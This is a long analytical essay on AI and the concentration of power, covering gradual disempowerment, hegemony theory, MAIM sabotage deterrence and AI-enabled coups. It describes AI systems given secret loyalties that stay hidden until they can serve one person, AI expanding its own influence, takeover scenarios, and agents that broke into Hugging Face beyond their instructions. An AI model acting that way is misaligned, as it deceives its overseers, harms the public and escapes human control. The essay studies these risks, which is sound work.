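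China has a chokepoint of its own. It refines most of the world's rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets and electronics, and in 2025 it restricted exports of several of them.

Adding up market shares at each stage can misrepresent this kind of power. If the United States, Taiwan and the Netherlands each control a step that nobody else can perform, each has close to 100 per cent of something essential. Each can stop production but needs the others to continue it. A chokepoint mostly lets its owner prevent things, which falls short of global dominance.

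It may not even give that ability to the company at the chokepoint. The export controls prevented sales that Nvidia wanted to make, so the US government had power over both Nvidia and its Chinese customers. Nvidia's enormous profits are not evidence against this, and inferring from them that Nvidia controls the AI industry would be the benefit fallacy.

Other governments have noticed their own dependence. Srivastava and Bullock quote a French government commission, which warned in 2024 that weak control of technology meant "a one-way dependence on other countries". India has declared that it must have its own "sovereign AI". Nvidia defines this as a nation's ability to produce AI with its own infrastructure, data, workforce and business networks, and considers Nvidia chips integral to it. A country that followed this approach might stop depending on an American cloud company but become more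 dependent on Nvidia, which is also American.

### How institutions could stop needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humanity could permanently lose its influence even if AI improved only gradually and no AI system tried to seize power. A country that loses access to chips through an embargo knows who cut it off, but humanity might lose its influence without anyone having taken it.

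Kulveit and colleagues think governments and markets serve people as well as they do partly because people deliberately steer them, by voting, striking or boycotting a company. They think it matters more that these institutions need people. A government has a reason to keep its citizens healthy and educated if they pay its taxes, staff its offices and fight in its wars. Similarly, shops sell coffee because people have money, and most people have money because somebody needs their work. Pay for labour has made up about 60 per cent of US gross domestic product for over a century.

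Machines have replaced workers before, but mostly at particular tasks. A calculator does sums, but a person still decides which sums are worth doing. If an AI system could also make those decisions, people might have no other work to move on to.

People could lose power to AI without anyone intending it. A company that had people check every decision would lose business to one that didn't. Employing a person also brings minimum wages, safety rules and payroll taxes, few of which apply to software. Students who expected AI to take over a trade would not spend years learning it, so human skills could decline before AI could do the work.

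In a simple model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise while people still do the tasks that AI can't, then collapse before automation is complete. Rising wages over the next few years would therefore not refute the argument.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish *relative* from *absolute* disempowerment. Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year, of which people's spending accounts for 70. It then grows to 1,000 units, mostly data centres and services that AI-run businesses sell to one another, while people's spending doubles to 140. People are twice as rich, but they are disempowered in relative terms because their share of the economy has fallen from 70 to 14 per cent, and what they want has much less effect on what gets made. The disempowerment would become absolute if AI businesses also bid up the price of land, energy and food until everything people buy costs three times as much.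 Their 140 units would then buy only what 47 did before, leaving them a third poorer than when they started. In the worst case, people could not afford to stay alive.

The best historical evidence comes from *rentier states*, whose governments live on income such as oil revenue instead of taxing their citizens. These governments tend to be less accountable, as one would expect if needing taxes makes other governments listen to their citizens. But citizens of the Gulf monarchies often live comfortably, so these cases support the prediction of relative disempowerment much better than the prediction of absolute disempowerment. Norway had been a democracy for decades before it found oil in 1969, and it has remained one. Perhaps institutions built while a government needed its citizens can last after that need has gone, although Norway still needs its citizens for nearly everything other than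 oil revenue.

Culture has depended on people too. A belief that killed everyone who held it would die out with them. If AI systems wrote, spread and read most text, this limit on harmful ideas would no longer apply. Kulveit and colleagues see a small early example in "Sydney", an unstable and sometimes hostile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot adopted in early 2023. Stories about Sydney spread online and entered the training data of later models, and users found they could easily get other companies' models to imitate it. But the stories spread mostly because people enjoyed them, so Sydney still depended on human readers.

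These institutions might not keep one another in check. If wages disappeared, for instance, the state could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this would shift the burden onto the state. People would then depend for their living on a government that no longer relied on them for revenue.

Dahl's measure can express what people would lose. Suppose that a government will withdraw an unpopular law with probability 0.1 if people do nothing and 0.7 if they hold a general strike. Their power over the government on this matter is

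M = 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6.

Once AI systems run the trains, the power stations and the tax office, a strike inconveniences hardly anybody and raises the probability only to 0.15, so M is 0.05. The right to strike has not changed, and the government has done nothing to the strikers. In Barnett and Duvall's terms, the power people had through striking came from their position as workers, and they hold that position only as long as someone needs workers.

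The government may not have gained the power the strikers lost. It can ignore them, but it may also be unable to change course if bringing people back into its offices would make it fall behind rival states. This would be nearly the opposite of Bostrom's singleton, which can by definition solve such coordination problems. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), which classifies AI dangers, likewise lists gradual loss of control as unintentional and caused by many systems rather than one.

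The AI researcher Paul Christiano had described something similar in a 2019 essay, *What failure looks like*. He thought machine learning would make people much better at getting what they can measure, which could cause "a slow-rolling catastrophe". For example, it is easier to train a system to reduce reported crime than to make people safe, and the system could reduce reports by discouraging victims from making them. As such systems took over more decisions, society would pursue these measurable goals more effectively, and people would find it harder to notice or correct the ways they differed from what people wanted.

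The other half of Christiano's essay is closer to AI takeover. It describes systems that develop a tendency to expand their own influence, which could end in a sudden breakdown. *Gradual Disempowerment* does not assume this tendency, and its argument is meant to hold even if every system does what its operator asked.

### Would owners and voters keep control?

People who doubt this argument often accept that ordinary workers could lose power but deny that everyone would. In the LessWrong discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, one critic expects shareholders to keep owning AI-run companies, get most of the surplus, and be able to spend it as they liked. The danger would then be a small group of very powerful owners. That could be terrible for everyone else, but the owners would have power in the ordinary sense.

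One of the paper's defenders replied that he had little idea what the companies he owned shares in were doing, and that many chief executives don't understand most of what happens in their own companies. The critic rejected this reply because shareholders don't need to understand a company to receive its profits. Companies currently do mostly serve their owners.

A better reply is that ownership depends on a state willing to enforce it. Someone who loses her savings today can go back to work, but someone who lost her shares in a fully automated economy would have nothing to fall back on. Shareholders could also lose power just by owning the wrong assets. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, who began the industrial revolution in a very strong position but still lost power to entrepreneurs. They did not starve, though, and many grew richer.

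People can also keep formal authority after they lose actual power. Britain's tax office is called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the king can't spend what it collects. Owners and ministers might end up in the same position, with AI systems managing everything in their name. But British kings lost their power partly through force, not only because nobody needed them. Parliament's side beheaded Charles I after a civil war, and James II fled the country when an army invaded. If owners lost control only after a similar struggle, somebody would have taken it from them.

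Voters have a more direct remedy. The critic asks why a politician could not win an election by pointing out that everyone is starving while the country builds gold statues of AI gods. Kulveit and colleagues expect elections to continue but matter less, as politicians come to rely on AI systems to tell them what the law is, draft new laws and carry them out. That explains how a government could drift away from what voters want on many small questions. It explains less convincingly how voters in a democracy would starve, because they would easily notice a famine. The argument is strongest for people who are getting richer, since they have little reason to complain about their shrinking share.

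Other critics think that aligning individual AI systems would be enough. If everyone had an AI adviser that did what they wanted, it would warn them that they were losing control and suggest what to do. A sceptic in the same discussion points out that people want contradictory things. Somebody might want a say in the future but also want to avoid causing trouble or questioning his beliefs. An adviser that respected his wishes could still lead him to an outcome he hated. The most important AI systems might also belong to ministries and companies, and would then serve those institutions even where the institutions had stopped serving people.

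Short-sightedness alone may cost people only part of their influence. The discussion quotes a calculation by Christiano in which misaligned AI has 1 per cent of the world's resources and people have the other 99. The AI spends everything it has on influencing the long-term future, and people spend a tenth. The AI's share of that spending is

1 / (1 + 9.9) = 0.09,

or about 9 per cent. He regards this as a one-time loss. People could copy whatever investments the AI made, so its share would not keep growing. This assumes that they, or AI systems working for them, can invest as well as it can.

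*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critical post, questions whether handing over decisions would be a loss. It argues that people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and that an aligned AI might give them more effective control over what happens to them. A patient is more likely to get what he wants by letting a good surgeon operate than by operating on himself. But he can choose another surgeon next time, and Kulveit and colleagues worry about a world in which people could not replace the AIs that make their decisions.

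The post also suggests that society could deal with these problems as they appeared, whereas an AI takeover might be obvious only when it was too late. But as the general strike example shows, people have the most leverage while institutions still need them, which is also when the harm is small and the benefits of AI are easiest to see. If society waited until a majority wanted to reverse the process, M might already have fallen from 0.6 to 0.05.

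### Would people put up with it?

The philosopher Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks that scenarios of gradual disempowerment leave out politics. In them, every change reinforces the last, and society slides towards catastrophe with hardly anyone organising against it. He finds this implausible because past technologies have provoked movements, laws and backlashes that changed how people used them. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's metaphor that a new technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it.

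Jedlička also argues that people react to what they expect. If depositors believe that a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail, even if it was sound. In the same way, the belief that AI was about to make people powerless could cause a social upheaval before AI could do so. Jedlička calls such an upheaval a *social singularity*.

He is right that *Gradual Disempowerment* says little about organised resistance, though it does consider the possibility that people will notice. It argues that companies which profit from replacing people will use their money to influence politics and public opinion, and that states that hold back will fall behind those that don't. Kulveit and colleagues offer more reasons than evidence for thinking these pressures would defeat resistance. The tobacco industry, one of their examples of money corrupting both politics and culture, held off regulation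 for decades but eventually lost much of the argument.

Resistance might not restore people's power, either. A government that feared unrest could automate its police sooner. Or one country could successfully restrict AI while its neighbour did not. Jedlička mainly argues that a steady decline is only one possible future, and that some of the others may be worse.

### Does power need someone to hold it?

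Lukes says in the Circus Bazaar preface that only agents can have social power. If he is right, it would be a mistake to say that AI, competition or "the system" has power over humanity at the end of Kulveit and colleagues' story. But people could still have lost their own power. The ferryman was an agent with power, and nothing in Lukes's view implies that someone else must gain it when he loses it. People can therefore be disempowered without anyone gaining power, but AI can dominate them only if it has power over them.

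Structural theorists would say that Lukes's restriction hides something, and his own preface helps their case. He describes a Marxist account of exploitation in which workers have to accept an employer's terms because a few people own the factories. The compulsion is impersonal, and he allows that the employers who benefit may themselves be dominated. He still counts exploitation as one of the ways some people exercise social power over others. If a labour market can work this way, it is hard to see why competition between automated companies could not.

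In 1993, Guzzini proposed keeping "power" for what agents do and calling the impersonal effects "governance". Barnett and Duvall object that governing people is a way of having power over them, so the two can't be opposites. They disagree mostly about the label, since both sides would describe what happened to the strikers in the same way. Guzzini's terms do help separate "who did this?" from "what happened to people?", two questions that arguments about AI tend to conflate.

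Lukes begins with a minimal sense of power, the capacity to produce effects. An AI system has power in this sense, and so does a thunderstorm. He adopts a narrower sense for social life. That restriction needs a reason, and his is that we hold the powerful responsible, which we can't do with a storm.

Lukes cites an argument from Farrell, Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans (2025) as another reason not to count AI systems as agents. They compare large AI models to print, libraries, markets and bureaucracies, which all gather and reorganise what people know. In their view, such models summarise and recombine human writing but don't revise their picture of the world in response to new evidence or develop goals of their own. Lukes adds that the models can't stand back and distinguish what is moral from what is merely customary.

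This description fits AI agents that act over long periods less well than it fits a model that answers questions. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 did things nobody had asked them to do and changed their plans as they learned more. Their aims arguably came from human training, but human aims have outside sources too. Whether an agent could distinguish what is right from what is customary seems less relevant, since many powerful people have been bad at this.

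Companies and states are a harder test for Lukes, because he accepts that groups can be agents. In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that a group can have a view that isn't simply the view of its members. Suppose three directors must decide whether to release an AI model, and agree that they should release it only if it is safe and there is demand for it.

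| | Is it safe? | Is there demand? | Release it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Director B | Yes | No | No |
| Director C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the company's rule is to vote on the reasons and act on the result, it will release the model, even though two of its three directors think it shouldn't. The decision belongs to the company more than to any majority within it. We still hold the company responsible, because it can pay damages, change its rules or lose its licence.

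Suppose AI systems gradually take over the company's work until the directors only sign what the systems put in front of them. A court could still fine the company, so by Lukes's test it would still be an agent with power. But Lukes says we are interested in the power of humans, and there may be no human in this company who can change what it does. He would have to say either that a collective agent can have power with no person in control, or that the company stopped being an agent at some point while its name, property and legal duties stayed the same. If he chose the first, he would find it hard to explain why a set of AI systems could have power when registered as a company but not otherwise.

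It still makes sense to look for people who are responsible before blaming a structure. A manager who automates her department because her competitors have done so may have no real choice, but legislators could have changed the rules for all of them. Lukes argued in 2021 that power can work through inaction, so he could say that the legislators had power over the workers and failed to use it on their behalf. This description would become less accurate as the legislators lost the ability to change the rules. Gradual disempowerment could therefore begin with people who are responsible for it in Lukes's sense and continue after they can no longer stop it.

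## Would the leading AI power rule the world or only lead it?

In some arguments for AI dominance, the holder of power is whichever country gets furthest ahead in AI, usually the United States or China. But a country can be far ahead and still have to persuade the others. The ancient Greeks had separate words for leadership of willing allies (*hegemonia*) and rule over subjects (*arche*). Athens moved from the first to the second. In 478 BC a group of cities that feared Persia asked Athens to lead their fleet, but when the island of Naxos tried to leave the alliance some years later, Athens besieged it and forced it to stay.

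Modern scholars use *hegemony* for the leading position of one actor in an order, but they disagree about what sustains it. Some point to the leader's superior strength, some to what it does for the others, and some to their consent to being led.

### Strength, leadership and consent

Robert Gilpin argued in *War and Change in World Politics* (1981) that the strongest state of an era, often the winner of its last great war, largely sets the rules for the rest. Defending that position becomes more and more expensive, while other states copy its methods and grow faster, until one of them challenges it. John Mearsheimer set a stricter standard in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001), defining a hegemon as a state so strong that no other could put up a serious fight against it. By that standard, the United States dominates the Western Hemisphere but has never dominated the world, mainly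 because armies can't easily conquer a great power on the far side of an ocean. Mearsheimer thought a state could dominate the world if it were able to devastate its rivals with nuclear weapons without fearing retaliation, but he considered this unlikely.

The economic historian Charles Kindleberger argued in *The World in Depression* (1973) that the slump of 1929 became so deep and long because no country stabilised the world economy. A leading country needed to keep buying other countries' goods, keep lending when private lenders stopped, and rescue banks in a panic. Britain was no longer able to do this, and the United States was unwilling. These services are *public goods*, which benefit countries whether or not they have helped to pay. In *After Hegemony* (1984), Robert Keohane argued that such an order might survive its leader's decline. He thought countries might keep the leader's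 institutions going because they help governments see what others are doing and reach agreements. The International Monetary Fund has outlasted a large fall in the American share of world output, but this is a weak test because the United States is still its largest shareholder.

The Italian Communist Antonio Gramsci used "hegemony" to explain why workers in Western Europe had not overthrown capitalism. He thought a ruling class governs most securely when it provides intellectual and moral leadership. It makes real concessions, and schools, churches and newspapers present its interests as everybody's. The police use force against those who remain unconvinced. In the 1980s Robert Cox applied this idea to world politics. He called a world order hegemonic when most states find it compatible with their own interests, so that the leader seldom has to use force.

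| | Why others go along | What they can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Hegemony by strength | Resistance would cost too much | Arm, find allies, or wait for the leader to decline |
| Hegemony by leadership | They benefit from what the leader provides | Refuse to contribute, or run the institutions themselves |
| Hegemony by consent | The order seems natural, or good for them | Change their minds |
| Bostrom's singleton | Any of these reasons | Nothing that threatens its supremacy |

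A singleton, whether its rule rests on force or consent, can prevent any threat to its supremacy. A hegemon may be unable to, even if it leads in all three ways. In the 1950s and 1960s the United States was by far the strongest country in the Western alliance, had paid for much of Western Europe's recovery, and was broadly popular there. Nevertheless, in 1966 President de Gaulle took France out of NATO's military command and told American troops to leave the country. The United States objected but withdrew them.

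### Will the others combine against the leader?

States *balance* when they arm themselves or form alliances to check another state that has become too powerful, as Britain, Russia, Austria and Prussia did against Napoleon. Waltz expected any dominant state to provoke balancing, however well it behaved, because others can't be sure how it will behave later. After the Soviet Union collapsed and left a single superpower, he predicted that new great powers would rise to balance it. In 2000 he still expected this, though he said his theory could not be used to predict when.

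William Wohlforth disagreed in *The Stability of a Unipolar World* (1999), arguing that the American lead was too large and covered too many kinds of power for anyone to find balancing worthwhile. Distance also discouraged balancing, because a country in Asia that armed itself against the United States would alarm its neighbours long before it alarmed Washington.

On Wohlforth's view, a moderate lead can provoke more opposition than an overwhelming one. Suppose the leader has 50 units of military power and three rivals have 20 each. Together the rivals outweigh the leader, but any two of them don't, so each has to rely on both of the others. If each keeps its promises with probability 0.8, the chance that both of a rival's partners do is 0.8², or 0.64, so joining the alliance may be a reasonable gamble. If the leader has 65 units, even the full alliance is too weak, and each rival may do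 better by befriending the leader.

Events since 1999 don't clearly favour either of them. No alliance formed against the United States even when it invaded Iraq in 2003 over the objections of several major powers. China has since built a huge navy and enlarged its nuclear arsenal, as Waltz would expect, but a country growing that fast might have done so anyway. In a 2007 study, Wohlforth and eight co-authors looked further back, mostly outside modern Europe, and found that balancing often failed. In ancient China, the state of Qin had no weapon that its six main rivals lacked, but it had conquered them all by 221 BC, partly by bribing their officials and breaking up their alliances.

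The American lead in AI seems to be the kind that provokes rivals. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, says the United States is ahead but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

### From costly to impossible

Restricting a rival's access to chips makes it harder for the rival to balance against the leading state. The leading state would have to overcome some obstacles that have little to do with the size of its economy to make balancing impossible.

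Nuclear retaliation is the most obvious. A country doesn't need to match the leader if it can destroy the leader's cities. Suppose it has 100 missiles, and the leader's AI-designed defences can stop each one with probability 0.99. The chance that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.63.

Defences that stop each missile with probability 0.999 would still leave an almost 10 per cent chance that at least one of a hundred gets through. This calculation assumes that the missiles succeed or fail independently, which they might not. Hacking the launch system could stop all of them, while a single type of decoy that fooled the defences could let them all through. The leader would also have to be confident of success before trying, without a realistic rehearsal.

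Rivals can also catch up. If one can steal the leader's model, or train an equally good one a year later, the advantage lasts at most a year. To prevent this, the leader would have to stop other countries from building comparable systems, which would mean monitoring or destroying data centres around the world for as long as it wanted to stay ahead. A country able to do that would already have much of the control that defines a singleton.

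The leading AI power might avoid a confrontation by simply growing, which Rose Hadshar calls "outgrowing the world". *Extreme power concentration* points out that no country now earns more than a quarter of world income, but one with a monopoly on advanced AI might end up with over 99 per cent if it grew faster than everyone else for long enough. Suppose it starts with a quarter and grows by 30 per cent a year while the rest of the world grows by 3 per cent. It passes half of world income in under five years but needs about 24 to reach 99 per cent. If it doubled its income every year, it would need between eight and nine years. Even eight years would give other governments time to build missiles, steal the technology or stop selling the leader what it needs. Hadshar thinks such complications make this outcome less likely but still possible for a very well-coordinated actor.

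A generous leader would face less opposition, because countries whose incomes were also rising quickly thanks to its technology would have more to lose by resisting. This would be the kind of hegemony Kindleberger described, and it would last only as long as those countries expected the generosity to continue.

### A decisive lead, or mutual sabotage?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that AI would overcome these obstacles quickly. He thought it plausible that AI systems could do the work of AI researchers by 2027. They might then make a decade's progress in a year or less, so a lead of a year or two could be decisive in war. He compared this to the 1991 Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition with far more advanced weapons crushed Iraq's army while suffering very few losses. Against nuclear-armed states, he imagined using sensors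 to find submarines and tiny drones to sabotage missiles on the ground. He wanted the United States to lead a coalition of democracies and offer to share the peaceful benefits of AI with countries that agreed not to race.

The Gulf War is good evidence that a technological lead can decide a battle in open desert against a country without nuclear weapons. But the coalition left Saddam Hussein in power for another twelve years, and when the Americans occupied Iraq, they spent years fighting insurgents. Aschenbrenner accepts in his own plan that winning is different from ruling, since he expected force to establish the lead but offered to share the benefits to get other countries to accept it.

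*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that other states would not allow anyone to get that far. A government that expects a rival's AI project to give it overwhelming power has a strong reason to stop the project first. It could spy on the project, corrupt its training runs, attack its power supply or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. The paper calls this standoff *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. It proposes ways to make the standoff more stable, for example by having states agree in advance which activities would provoke sabotage, and by building data centres away from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

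MAIM is a form of balancing that doesn't require an alliance. In the earlier example, three rivals had to trust one another before any of them could resist, but a country with good hackers could sabotage a data centre by itself. It would only have to delay the leader until the others caught up, not win a war.

Critics doubted that the threat would work. Jason Ross Arnold argued in 2025 that governments could not observe their rivals' progress well enough, because a breakthrough might come from a better method rather than a visibly larger data centre. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney pointed out that AI improves gradually, so there may be no obvious moment to strike. If a rival has a 60 per cent chance of noticing a dangerous project in time, and sabotage then has a 50 per cent chance of working, the rival has only a 30 per cent chance of stopping the project. A government that expected its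 project to let it rule the world might accept those odds. A rival afraid of missing the right moment, however, might attack a harmless project.

Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied that deterrence doesn't need perfect information. They suggested that the danger sign should be an attempt to have AI systems improve AI with hardly any human involvement. That is more specific than "superintelligence", but it still needs a threshold, since AI companies already use AI in much of their research. The proposal also can't remove the risk of war, because it relies on both sides expecting attacks on data centres to stay limited, and a government that had lost its most valuable project might not expect that.

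All these arguments assume that a superintelligence would do what its owners wanted. Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, has since expressed doubts about this. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes a November 2026 essay in which he finds it hard to imagine humans keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than they are. If he is right, the country that wins the race won't rule anyone, and its rivals have a reason to stop it even if they trust its government.

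### What Washington means by dominance

An executive order of January 2025 made it American policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". In the foreword to his AI Action Plan that July, President Trump called for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". Although this sounds like Mearsheimer's hegemon, much of the plan is about exporting complete packages of American chips, models and software so that allies build on them instead of on a rival's. This kind of dominance depends on customers, who can choose another supplier.

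Officials also describe the lead as protection. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC in November 2026 that American laboratories "are our shield against SI" (short for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI), as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi did not discuss Nvidia's Huang* (2026). He may well mean this, since AI that finds weaknesses in software can help to repair them. But the United States could use the same AI to break into Chinese networks, and Beijing cannot check which use Washington intends. International relations scholars call this a *security dilemma*, in which what one state does to feel safe makes another feel less safe.

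The American and Chinese governments have both wanted to talk about AI. They held their first dialogue on it in September 2026, chaired by Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng. After Xi Jinping visited Washington later that month, they agreed to meet again in November and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Trump wrote that Xi seemed to like the name "super intelligence". According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, the Chinese foreign ministry would say only that it respected the American wording. In this small case, the self-described world leader in AI could not get its main rival to adopt its name for the technology.

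Even the incident channel will take work. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other. He thinks a likely trigger would be an AI agent that breaks into websites in either country.

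Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major operation should start without a person involved. VOA notes that the written statements from the talks don't include this. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* also reports Bessent's view that the agreement would not affect the competition for supremacy. Three days before the meeting, the US government had tightened its restrictions on advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. The two sides scheduled the next round of AI talks for 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report by the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網.

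China has responded to the American lead in several ways that a ruled country could not. Bessent says it has ordered few of the Nvidia H200 chips it can buy under licence because it is trying to build its own, though he thinks it is many years behind. It has threatened countermeasures against the new chip rules, and its suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire in late November, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Xi has also made a bid for leadership in Kindleberger's sense, although China isn't in the lead technologically. He has offered developing countries help with open-source AI and proposed a shared platform for the BRICS group, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026).

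American allies have choices too. Australia agreed to hold its own AI dialogue with China in the same week as the Shenzhen talks, according to 聯合新聞網's *大陸澳洲共建AI對話機制*. It can do this while remaining a US ally.

### Soldiers who can refuse

A government that dominated the world would also have to control its own country, and rulers have always needed other people's help to do that. Hannah Arendt, in *On Violence* (1970), reserved the word "power" for what people have when they act together. She thought a tyrant has only violence, and that even he depends on secret police and informers who go along with him. Robot soldiers could change this, she wrote, because they might let one man destroy whomever he pleased by pushing a button.

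Gene Sharp based a theory of resistance on the same dependence in *The Politics of Nonviolent Action* (1973). A ruler needs clerks to collect taxes, engineers to run the railways and soldiers to use force, so if enough of them stop obeying, he loses his power. In August 1991 Soviet hardliners detained President Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow, but the troops they were counting on did not storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days.

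Sharp's theory that rulers depend on their subjects' cooperation doesn't apply to every subject. A ruler who wants a region's land but has no use for its inhabitants may not care if they refuse to work. A ruler also doesn't need most people's cooperation if a well-paid minority with guns can frighten the rest, though rulers have always needed some people to cooperate.

The number of people he needs matters a great deal. Suppose that a coup requires 100 officers, each with a 2 per cent chance of refusing or telling someone. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them go along is

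0.98¹⁰⁰ = 0.13.

With only five officers, it is 0.90. Real officers also watch one another. Naunihal Singh, who studied coup attempts in Ghana, argues in *Seizing Power* (2014) that soldiers mostly want to be on the winning side, which is why plotters rush to the radio station to announce that they have already won.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could let a few people, or even one, do without those officers. A head of state could order military systems that obey him personally instead of the law. Somebody inside an AI company could give its systems a *secret loyalty*, making them behave normally until they had a chance to serve that person. If those systems then helped to build their successors, they might pass the loyalty on, and it could reach the armed forces years later. A small group could also keep the best systems for itself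 and use them to plan, hack and design weapons while everyone else had weaker ones. Hadshar's later article adds that a country or company with a large lead in hacking could take over military systems that others had built.

A hundred copies of one AI system would all make the same decision about joining a coup. If there is a 2 per cent chance that the system refuses, there is a 98 per cent chance that every copy joins, however many the plot needs. This could also protect a country, because if the developers had trained the system well enough to refuse illegal orders, no copy would obey a would-be dictator. Davidson and his co-authors therefore recommend building such refusals into AI systems and having outsiders check for secret loyalties. They also want several organisations to have access to the most advanced capabilities.

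Hadshar acknowledges that coups almost never happen in mature democracies, and armies may be slow to hand their weapons to machines. She replies that competition could rush armies into it, and that a few battalions have sometimes taken over a country because the rest of the army stayed out of it. Plotters might therefore need only a small automated force. Governing afterwards would be harder, because the robots that seized the capital could not necessarily run its hospitals. People could still go on strike, so Sharp's argument would still apply until machines could also do most civilian work.

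### When does concentrated power become extreme?

In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Imogen Stead and Hamish Hobbs define the worst cases. They call power concentration extreme when AI enables one actor or a small group to acquire power, that actor or group uses it to severely disempower a majority of people, and this becomes so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. They define power much as Weber did.

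In this definition, "a majority" means a majority of the world's people. A dictator who took over the United States would directly rule about 4 per cent of them, and even China and India together have a little over a third. So a coup in any one country would not meet the definition unless that country could also dominate others, which again raises the problems of balancing and retaliation. Hadshar similarly points out that no single institution, not even the most powerful government, makes all the important decisions about the future.

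Entrenchment is the hardest part to establish. Stead and Hobbs list several ways it could happen. A leader with loyal AI would no longer need generals and officials who might turn on him. His lead over rival countries might keep reinforcing itself. AI systems could preserve his values after his death, when regimes often change course. These are reasons to expect a regime to last, but many people in 1985 had good reasons to expect the Soviet Union to last, and it collapsed in 1991. Nobody can observe that a regime will never fall, so applying the definition in practice means checking whether each of the usual ways of removing it still works.

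Stead and Hobbs sort power into economic, political, military and epistemic or ideological kinds. The sociologist Michael Mann had used nearly the same list in *The Sources of Social Power* (1986). Ideological power comes from shaping what people believe and find meaningful, economic power from organising production and exchange, military power from organised violence, and political power from running the state. Mann thought none of the four always determines the others. For example, Pope Gregory VII had few soldiers, but he excommunicated the German king Henry IV in 1076 and made him wait in the snow for three days in January 1077 before forgiving him. In 1084 Henry took Rome with an army and installed a different pope.

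Some people who study power concentration now use Mann's scheme to ask where AI could replace the people each source depends on, such as preachers and journalists, workers, soldiers, and officials. The scheme shows what a would-be ruler still lacks. For example, an AI company might earn a tenth of the world's income but have no army. But AI might also make the four sources less separate than they were in Henry's time. If one company's model wrote the news, managed factories, aimed weapons and processed tax returns, whoever controlled the model would have a share in all four.

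Mann makes another distinction that may be even more useful here, between *despotic* power, which is what rulers can do without negotiating with society, and *infrastructural* power, which is the state's ability to carry out its decisions throughout the country. Ancient emperors could have anyone within reach beheaded, but they knew little about what went on in distant villages. A modern democratic government can't execute people at whim, but it has records of what most of them earn and takes tax out of their wages before they are paid. It relies on many officials, firms and taxpayers to do this, and needing their cooperation helps restrain it. AI could supply infrastructural power without these people, so a ruler could have both kinds of power at once.

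### Rule without followers

Whether such a ruler would be a hegemon depends on the account of hegemony. Gilpin and Mearsheimer would readily say yes, since superior strength is enough for them. For Gramsci, a government that rules only by force dominates people without hegemony, which it has either lost or never had. Kindleberger's leader could still provide public goods to people who had no way to help or hinder him, but it would be odd to call him a leader if he didn't need anyone to follow him.

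The ruler would also be dependent. In AD 193 the Praetorian Guard, whose job was to protect the Roman emperor, murdered Pertinax and auctioned off his throne. A dictator whose army, police and civil service all ran on one AI system would depend on that system even more completely than Pertinax depended on his guard. He would also depend on any engineer able to change it. If the system had goals of its own, his reliance on it might lead to an AI takeover.

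Rulers may prefer consent in any case, because it takes less effort than force. Hadshar imagines a future much closer to Gramsci's idea of rule through consent than to a coup. Executives from AI companies sit on a government council whose systems all run on one company's technology. By 2035 they are strong enough to seize control, but they see no need to. Their AI systems draft most of the proposals and evaluate the options, and when citizens ask their own AI advisers about this, the advisers say that everything is in the national interest.

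Bahrami (2025), a design researcher at Lancaster University, calls this sort of hegemony "AIgemony". He defines it as influence and control that people exercise through interaction with AI, and that lets some of them shape "dominant narratives". These are stories, such as the American Dream, that make an unequal arrangement look natural. He thinks AI can change these stories in ways that nobody planned, and he treats it as neither a mere tool of the elite nor an agent with intentions.

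He lists six differences from traditional hegemony. The most interesting is that AIgemony can target individuals. In Gramsci's account, the ruling class needed a shared common sense, which schools and newspapers took a long time to create. An AI system could give each person a separate reason to accept the same government, without an elaborate ideology. This would make opposition harder to organise, because people would have no common story to reject. So far the evidence is weak. In the large persuasion experiment of 2025, tailoring messages to individuals added little to their effect.

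Bahrami's other claims are less convincing. He says that people under AIgemony are often unaware of their oppression, but gives no test that would distinguish them from people who are content. To illustrate, he asked ChatGPT the same question about the right to freedom twice, once for each side of a conflict, and got noticeably different answers. One pair of answers can't show a consistent slant, let alone whom it serves. He also says the technology giants are more powerful than Western governments, though the American government has repeatedly stopped Nvidia from selling its chips.

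He disagrees with Stead and Hobbs about whether this kind of control would last. They fear an order that nobody could reverse, while he thinks AIgemony is unstable because people can use the same technology to check facts, compare accounts and spread their own stories. That seems right as long as people can choose among several AI systems controlled by different owners. A ruler could remove that choice by banning all systems except his own, but he would then need people or machines to enforce the ban.
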